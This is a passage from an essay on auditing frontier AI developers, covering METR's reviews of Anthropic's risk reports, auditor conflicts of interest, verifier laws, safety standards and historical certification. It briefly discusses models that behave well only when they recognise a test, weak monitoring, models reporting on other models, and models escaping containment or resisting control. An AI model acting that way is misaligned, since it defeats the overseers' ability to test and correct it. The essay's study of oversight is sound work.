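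The internal report also contained examples, omitted from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In terms of the formula, S was higher than anyone could have learned from the public report. This did not change the verdict, presumably because C was low enough to keep the risk small anyway, but it would matter a great deal for a more capable model.

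### Publishing the findings

METR's first high-access assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, came out on 5 November. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report was worded less confidently. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible but would have misled most readers.

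METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk being audited. METR was free to state its main conclusions on risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much was withheld, but they still have to trust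 METR's account of that evidence.

News reports can also leave out an audit's caveats. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

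Auditors can follow up by checking whether the company fixed what they criticised. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised another review if the revision changed METR's opinion. A better-argued report is useful, but it does not necessarily make the models safer.

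### What an audit cannot settle

Auditors cannot be sure that a model behaves the same way when it does not think it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving. Auditors could then say with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of misbehaviour in similar situations is below 0.3 per cent. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. The auditors would not know which tests the model had recognised. Reading its raw reasoning or examining its internal workings may help, which is a strong argument for giving auditors the deeper access that METR has at Anthropic.

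Fast releases also make findings go out of date. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the date the risk report covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends stating the assumptions behind each finding and treating the finding as expired when they no longer hold. Auditors could examine slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for the rest.

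Few people are qualified to audit a frontier AI developer. After Anthropic's first scan of the 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million still needed a closer look. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours every working day, would take about 13 years to get through them. Anthropic used Claude instead, which is probably unavoidable but means relying on one Claude model to report the misbehaviour of others. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so the shortage is one of expertise as well as money. Demand for auditors will grow because the White House has given six companies until 31 December to hire outside ones. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

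Even a perfect audit may have no effect, because nobody has to act on it. METR can report that a model has plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but it cannot delay the next model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading, because they have the power of the state behind them. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the search for its transcripts uncovered a real incident. But none of these assessments gives the overseer the power to refuse, and that will not change unless a law, insurer or customer attaches consequences to the result.

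### Reading a published audit

A reader who wants to know how much an audit is worth should look for the following:

- **The claim, the models and the date.** "The risk is low" means little without them, and an opinion on July's models does not cover a model released in November.
- **Agreement with the conclusion or with the argument.** METR accepted that the risk was low while rejecting much of the case for it. A company's press release may mention only the agreement.
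- **A result that would have changed the verdict.** The report should explain how the auditors could have detected a problem, ideally by planting some bad behaviour to see whether the monitors caught it.
- **Refused requests.** An auditor who saw everything it asked for may have asked for too little, but a list of refusals shows where the company did not want anyone to look.
- **Redactions and vetoes.** The report should disclose who could block or edit it, whether they did, and which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which could make such disclosures easier to compare.
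- **The company's response.** The best sign is a dated change that cost the developer something, such as a postponed release or a restriction on internal use.

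## Choosing and paying the auditor

A developer that dislikes an audit can usually hire a different auditor next time. An auditor that wants to keep the work therefore has a financial reason to be lenient.

Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer that does not deserve to pass. If it fails the developer, it loses the contract. If it passes the developer, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds out and makes it pay a $50 million penalty, so the expected cost is $0.5 million. Honesty costs the auditor ten times as much. It pays only when

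p × L > q × F

where p is the chance of being caught, L the penalty, q the chance that an honest verdict loses the client, and F the income that would go with it. If q is 1, then p would have to exceed 10 per cent or L would have to exceed $500 million. The example exaggerates a little because a fee is not all profit. At a 20 per cent margin the auditor would lose only $1 million a year by being honest, but that is still twice the expected penalty.

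An auditor can favour its client without lying, by giving it the benefit of every doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this bias can be unconscious as well as conscious. It also points out that assessors need a developer's goodwill to get access to its future models. Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations can therefore have a reason to please developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own embedded assessors.

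### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has made highly polluting plants hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to its pollution regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

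Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233 plants, for a reform with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
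2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

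The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of these plants, but did not use the results to reward or punish anyone.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than merely attracting honest ones.

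Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed group's plants than at the comparison group's. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

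The worst polluters responded most because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. Plants less than 50 per cent over the limit faced these penalties in under 10 per cent of cases. Honest audits made plants cleaner because the regulator was likely to punish bad results. A frontier AI developer faces much less risk of punishment for a bad audit result.

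Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately, and without random assignment, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if they were back-checked. The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

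### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded those securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad forecasting explains part of this, because house prices fell further than almost anyone expected. But Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

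Competition among credit rating agencies let issuers shop for a good rating, even though three agencies dominated the market and had valuable reputations to protect. The law made matters worse by relying on these ratings. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds could buy nothing else, so issuers needed a high rating even if investors doubted it. Liability did little to restrain the agencies, because American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims, but not until 2015.

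Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP could sell them throughout the European Union because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had chosen and paid, had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

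The PIP case is weak evidence that competition for clients made the certifier lenient, because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland. It is much better evidence of the danger of relying on a certificate without knowing what the certifier examined. European law let PIP sell its implants once the certifier had approved its design file and quality system, but patients could reasonably assume that somebody had tested the implants. An AI certificate could mislead people in the same way if the verifier had read a developer's safety procedures but never checked whether its staff followed them.

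Certifiers' liability was also uncertain. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. When a certifier's duties are this unclear and take a decade of litigation to settle, it has little reason to pay for deeper checks in advance. The EU has since required surprise audits at least once every five years.

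### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several American proposals would give private verifiers an official role in AI. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who compares the idea to bank supervision, calls his "private governance". Fathom, the nonprofit that also funded the CSIS work on AI insurance, turned Ball's version into model legislation. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes.

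The case for private verifiers, as Weil summarises it, is that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and rules written in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their tests. Fathom adds that companies would volunteer for certification because it would give them a trusted seal and some help in court. It names financial auditing and product certification as models. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows that financial auditing needs strong safeguards.

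The main difficulty has been deciding how much protection in court to offer certified developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could have overcome with evidence.

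Full immunity would have removed the incentive that liability gives certified developers to add safeguards beyond those the certificate required. Immunity also makes the certificate more valuable, which gives developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

Governor Newsom signed a much weaker SB 813, with neither shield in it, on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but a conflict of interest remains because the developer can respond to a critical report by hiring a different IVO the following year.

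Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which takes effect in October 2027, sets up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. A certified developer may use its certificate as evidence when private parties sue over injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the certificate covers. The developer cannot use the certificate against the state's attorney general, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

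With these sensible limits, the certificate protects developers much less than California first proposed. But the Act does not specify who pays the verifiers. It only requires applicants to describe how they will avoid conflicts of interest. Each applicant also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, subject to the department's approval. Developers might therefore be able to choose a verifier with easier standards, as well as one that applies its standards more leniently. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, which is probably too soon to learn whether certified models cause less harm.

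### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Weil argues that client-paid IVOs would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies. Verifiers that need repeat business would grade leniently, and the most lenient would win more clients. Defenders of the model often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product certifier paid by its clients. Weil replies that manufacturers gain from a trustworthy mark because people want a toaster that won't burn their own house down. The same incentive does not apply to much of the danger from frontier AI, which falls on people who are not customers.

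Defenders mainly answer that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily. Connecticut's commissioner could do so if a verification process proved misleading, or if a certified model caused the kind of harm it was meant to avoid and the verifier's methods were at fault. Weil objects that spotting lax grading takes a public body with the expertise to question technical judgments and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

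The Gujarat experiment gives each side some support. The regulator there could already decertify dishonest auditors, yet false reporting was routine. If the $50 million penalty in the opening example were instead the value of a lost licence, it would still hardly worry an auditor with a 1 per cent chance of losing the licence. But the experiment suggests that a government can police verifiers without redoing all their work. Re-measuring a fifth of the readings, together with the other reforms, removed most of the false reports.

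Weil's objection is therefore strongest where nobody can easily repeat the verifier's work. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A judgment that the overall risk is low is much harder to check, because two competent teams could honestly disagree. Revocation after a certified model has caused harm is also little use against a catastrophe, since the warning would come too late.

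### Comparing the remedies

The table shows five remedies, each applied on its own to the auditor in the opening example, assuming that a back-check always exposes an undeserved pass and that the auditor owns $100 million.

| Arrangement | Income lost by failing the client | Expected penalty for an undeserved pass | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $5m | $0.5m | Leniency pays |
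| Pooled fees, client still chooses | $5m | $0.5m | The pool pays whichever lenient auditor the client picks |
| Random assignment | None, if the client cannot withhold the fee | $0.5m | Bribes and careless work |
| Fixed term that nobody can cut short or renew | None from this client | $0.5m | A lenient reputation attracts other clients |
| Back-checks on 20 per cent of audits | $5m | $10m | Some judgments are hard to repeat |
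| Liability up to everything the auditor owns | $5m | $1m | The auditor cannot pay for a catastrophe |

Of these measures, only back-checks raise the auditor's expected penalty above the fee. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency but gives the auditor little reason to work hard, so it works well combined with back-checks. Pooling fees achieves little if the client still chooses the auditor, but it makes random assignment easier to run because the client cannot withhold the fee.

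Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that even a small levy on the industry could pay for many more audits, but it does not recommend a payment model, because there is so little evidence on which works. Someone other than the developers would need to control pooled funds, because otherwise the auditors would depend on all the developers together.

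Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year. Qualified AI assessors are scarce, and they specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks. An auditor also needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex cases. A public body could pick a team at random from a short list of qualified ones and appoint it for three years, at a set fee and with set rights of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors.

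Back-checkers, like the engineering colleges, should not compete with auditors for clients. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, are plausible candidates. They could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests and confirm that the auditor saw the evidence it cites. They could also plant some misbehaviour in a model's records to see whether the auditor notices it.

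Auditor liability would help but would not be enough on its own. Courts could make auditors pay for negligence, such as certifying a safeguard they never examined. If auditors had to pay for every honest mistake, small nonprofits would probably stop auditing. Weil would rely on compulsory insurance instead.

An audit requirement does not by itself make auditors independent of the developers they audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Both would increase demand for auditors but let developers choose them. California has more room to do better, because SB 813 requires the state to write procedures for suspending verifiers but does not specify how to detect bad ones, so the state could use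 random back-checks of their work.

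## Writing a safety standard and certifying to it

Auditors and licensed verifiers need a written standard to check a developer against. Private committees write most of these standards. Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. If the standard has the wrong requirements, even an honest and independent certifier will approve dangerous products.

### How a committee makes a standard

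EN 18286, the first standard written to support the European Union's AI Act, took 41 months to get from a request to legal effect. It went through most of the usual steps:

1. **Proposal.** In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of AI standards. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a national standards body usually makes the proposal.
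2. **Committee.** CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
3. **Draft.** The experts write the text. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
4. **Comment and vote.** The draft came out on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. After public comment, national bodies vote. Consensus does not require unanimity. ISO, for example, needs two-thirds of participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.
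5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The law now presumes that a provider that follows the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act, and the authorities have to prove otherwise.
6. **Accreditation.** Where a standard leads to certificates, an accreditation body checks that the certifiers are competent and impartial.
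7. **Revision.** ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years.

Writing a standard is slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that an AI agent can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double ten times while a committee spends 41 months on a standard.

The other European standards are even later. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October they agreed to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A year later, EN 18286 was still the only one of the standards to have taken effect.

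*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, postponed some of the Act's rules and cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the standards' delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, new legal requirements, and the difficulty of reaching consensus on such a large and diverse committee. It is plausible that nobody stalled on purpose, but a company that would rather not face the rules still benefits when the committee takes longer to agree.

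### Who can afford to take part

The main expense of committee work is staff time. If an engineer who costs an employer €150,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on a standard for 41 months, the employer spends about €100,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, and could recover it many times over from one clause that saved it a month of testing. The expense is harder to bear for a consumer group, which earns nothing from a stricter clause.

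Public funding gives experts a little help. StandICT, an EU-backed programme for experts on digital standards, has given over €7 million to more than 900 of them, an average of roughly €7,800 each. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), so industry was not the only interest represented.

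Outsiders have found the work hard to follow. An author at the AI Standards Hub writes that, until the first drafts became public, people could get a clear picture only through insider access to meetings or by piecing together fragments of minutes. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Secrecy matters because a weak clause is easiest to remove before the vote.

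### A good process and a dangerous model

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for risks and what records to keep. A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve in a test. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI.

Suppose a developer is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and tests whether its new model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Testers get usable help in 40 of 1,000 attempts. A risk committee decides that a filter will make the remaining risk acceptable, records its reasons and approves the release. The filter turns out to be easy to bypass. A certifier could still find that the developer meets the standard, because the standard lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A performance standard might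 allow at most one success in 1,000 attempts with the filter on, and this model would fail it. Responsible Care's certification had the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because it set no limit on emissions.

Management standards cover some dangers that a test of a finished product would miss, such as the Hugging Face breach. A process rule requiring staff to check containment before every training run might have helped.

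### The main AI standards in late 2026

| Instrument | What assessors examine | Who assesses | How often | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited certifiers | Three-year certificate, with yearly checks | Only as far as the organisation's own risk criteria include it |
| EN 18286 | How a provider of high-risk AI manages quality | Usually the provider itself, and for some uses an approved outside body | Before sale, and after a substantial change | Not its subject |
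| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC tests the agent. Auditors accredited by AIUC review the controls. | Tests every quarter, review every year | Two controls on misuse |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nothing formally | Members compare their own practices with it | No fixed schedule | Its main subject |

The Commission asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the difference when it says the new standard "changes everything". The Commission has also requested standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which could set measurable limits, but they are not finished.

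None of these European standards is aimed specifically at frontier models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control but does not give them the same legal presumption. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the code's process commitments, which is to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. Assigning these roles clearly would be useful, but a developer could do so and still release a dangerous model.

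AIUC-1 comes closest to a performance standard. The insurer AIUC launched it in 2025, with more than 50 controls in six areas. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process as seen by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC looks for gaps in a client's controls, helps the client fix them, and attacks the client's AI agent to see whether it leaks data or misuses its tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm, says each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

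AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The client limits which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, then a tester tries to make it exceed those limits. This tests the agent's behaviour, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not, but the certificate covers only the agent examined. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide what to submit. Zeltser is also uneasy that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad certificates.

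The two controls on catastrophe are much weaker than those on refunds. One covers cyberattacks and the other catastrophic misuse, which Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* says includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a client must "implement or document" guardrails, and Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy such requirements. Both controls are about people misusing an agent, so neither addresses a model that resists its developer. AIUC accepts that certification does not guarantee safety.

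The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. These are the right subjects, and the Forum's members know more about them than most standards committees do. But nobody certifies members against the guidance. Certifiers therefore have very few standards for catastrophic risk to certify against, although federal minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due in January 2027.

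### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity was a new fire hazard in the late nineteenth century, and insurers paid for the damage. In 1894, with their backing, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau began testing electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, because they lost money if it approved something dangerous.

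UL had a practical advantage over any AI certifier. If one lamp passes a test, thousands of others made the same way will probably pass too, and customers can do little to change them. But a business can give a certified AI agent new tools and a new model in an afternoon, so the agent in use may differ from the one that was tested.

It is much harder to say how many fires UL prevented. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and the AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, presents UL as a model for AI but gives no figures for electrical fires. Wiring codes, city inspectors, fuses and better insulation also made electricity safer, so a fall in fires would not show how much UL contributed. The article also credits a crash-testing institute set up by insurers with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the institute opened in 1959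 and cannot explain any fall before then. UL is good evidence that insurers will pay for tests and that manufacturers will submit to them, but weaker evidence of how large the benefit is.

### Steam boilers

The record for boilers is better, though it has large gaps. In the 1850s American boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God, and factory owners assumed they would lose a worker or two. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

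The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. It combined insurance with inspection, and Munich Re's *The history of HSB* says the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers. Munich Re owns the company, so it has reason to describe it favorably.

*The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880, about 75 per cent more than in a typical year of the 1850s. Industry had far more boilers by then, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen, and Hartford insured only some of them. But 14 years of private inspection had not ended the explosions. Engineers founded ASME that year, mainly to exchange technical information, although legend has it that the explosions were the reason.

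States acted after more disasters. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state passed a boiler law two years later. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers now had to satisfy different rules in different states, so they had good reason to want a common code. ASME published its boiler code in 1915, and states and cities wrote it into law. Many also accepted inspections by insurers, so they didn't have to hire all the inspectors themselves.

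Boiler explosions are now rare. ICW Group, an insurer, gives a more recent count of 127 deaths in 23,338 accidents involving boilers and other pressure vessels, about one death for every 184 accidents. It blames 83 per cent of the accidents on human error or ignorance, including poor maintenance and bad repairs. A design code alone cannot prevent such mistakes, which is one reason to keep inspecting boilers after installation.

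Instead of regular inspections, St. Louis law required a licensed engineer on site whenever a high-pressure boiler was running, and the city argued that this amounted to constant inspection, as Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City’s Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017) reports. In April 2017, part of a steam system exploded at a St. Louis box factory and killed several people, including one of the factory's three licensed engineers. The federal Chemical Safety Board examined corrosion in the system and a repair from 2012. An inspector who opens a vessel can see rust that an engineer watching the gauges would miss. One accident does not prove that the city's boilers were more dangerous than others, and an inspector might have missed the damage.

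Nobody can say precisely how much insurers, the code and state laws each contributed to making boilers safer, because the three came to overlap and steel and manufacturing also improved. The insurers showed that inspection was practical, but they could only inspect boilers whose owners bought insurance. The code gave manufacturers and inspectors one set of requirements. State law probably mattered most for the worst boilers, because careless owners could otherwise have ignored both the insurers and the code. Frontier AI has no comparable law yet, and very little that resembles the code.

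### Why boilers were easier than AI

When a boiler bursts, everyone can agree that it has failed. Engineers also know which measurements predict the failure. For a simple cylindrical boiler, ignoring weaknesses at the seams,

safe pressure = (strength of steel × thickness) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

If a boiler has a radius of 30 inches and walls of half-inch steel that breaks at 60,000 pounds per square inch, its safe pressure is 200 pounds per square inch with a safety factor of five. If rust has removed half the thickness, the safe pressure drops to 100. An inspector can measure the metal, then fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to 300. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler will usually leak during the test instead of exploding.

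No formula like this connects measurements of an AI model to the chance of a catastrophe. A committee could set a pass mark for a test of biological knowledge, but its members would be guessing how much a model with a given score adds to the danger. Unlike a boiler, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Boiler engineers also had many failures to study, including 159 explosions in 1880 alone, but nobody wants to learn about AI catastrophes by letting them happen.

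Some parts of AI safety can be tested against a fixed standard, as boilers are. A containment standard could require that hired attackers, given two weeks and full knowledge of the system, fail to get a model from its training environment onto the internet. Another standard could set a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a filter on biological weapons. Different teams could repeat these tests, and developers have already had enough containment failures in 2026 to learn from. But a committee writing a standard on whether a model would resist human control can currently ask for little more than careful procedures and honest records.

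## Using investment, shares and votes

Investors can ask a developer for safeguards that no standards committee has agreed on yet, and refuse to pay if the developer says no. Roughly in order, an investor can:

1. **Refuse to fund.** The developer has to find the money elsewhere or do without it.
2. **Attach conditions.** The contract could require outside audits, a security budget or a seat on the board.
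3. **Engage privately.** Large shareholders meet executives and directors to ask for changes.
4. **File a proposal.** Shareholders vote on it at the annual meeting, but in the United States the result usually does not bind the company.
5. **Vote against directors.** If enough shareholders join in, they can replace the people in charge.
6. **Sue.** An investor can claim that the company misled shareholders or that its directors broke their duties, but a judgment may take years.
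7. **Sell.** The investor stops profiting from the company, and somebody else owns the shares.

Investors have the most influence while a company needs their money. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It receives nothing when those buyers resell their shares.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) gives boards advice that an investor could turn into conditions for investing. A company should decide in advance who can pause a release and who can override the pause. Its finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before anyone approves a launch. Managers who bypass a safeguard should face consequences.

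### Why selling rarely hurts a company

Economists call selling shares "exit" and keeping them to argue for change "voice". Exit is supposed to work because heavy selling lowers the share price, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. But other investors can buy the shares, and they need only a small discount if the shares behave much like the rest of the market.

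Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, a simplified version of their result is

rise in cost of capital = P × m × (s ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − ρ²)

where P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, m is the targeted companies' share of the whole market, s is the fraction of investors' money that refuses to hold them, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and everyone else's.

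Suppose P is 6 per cent, frontier developers make up a tenth of the market, the correlation is 0.8, and investors with a fifth of all money refuse to own these developers. The developers' cost of capital then rises by 0.054 percentage points, or about $49 million a year on the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised. A developer that would have built a data centre for a 10 per cent return now needs 10.054 per cent, which would stop very few projects. Even if investors with half of all money refused, the rise would be about 0.2 points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude from market data that divestment has too little effect to change companies' investment decisions, and advise investors with social goals to keep their shares and use their votes.

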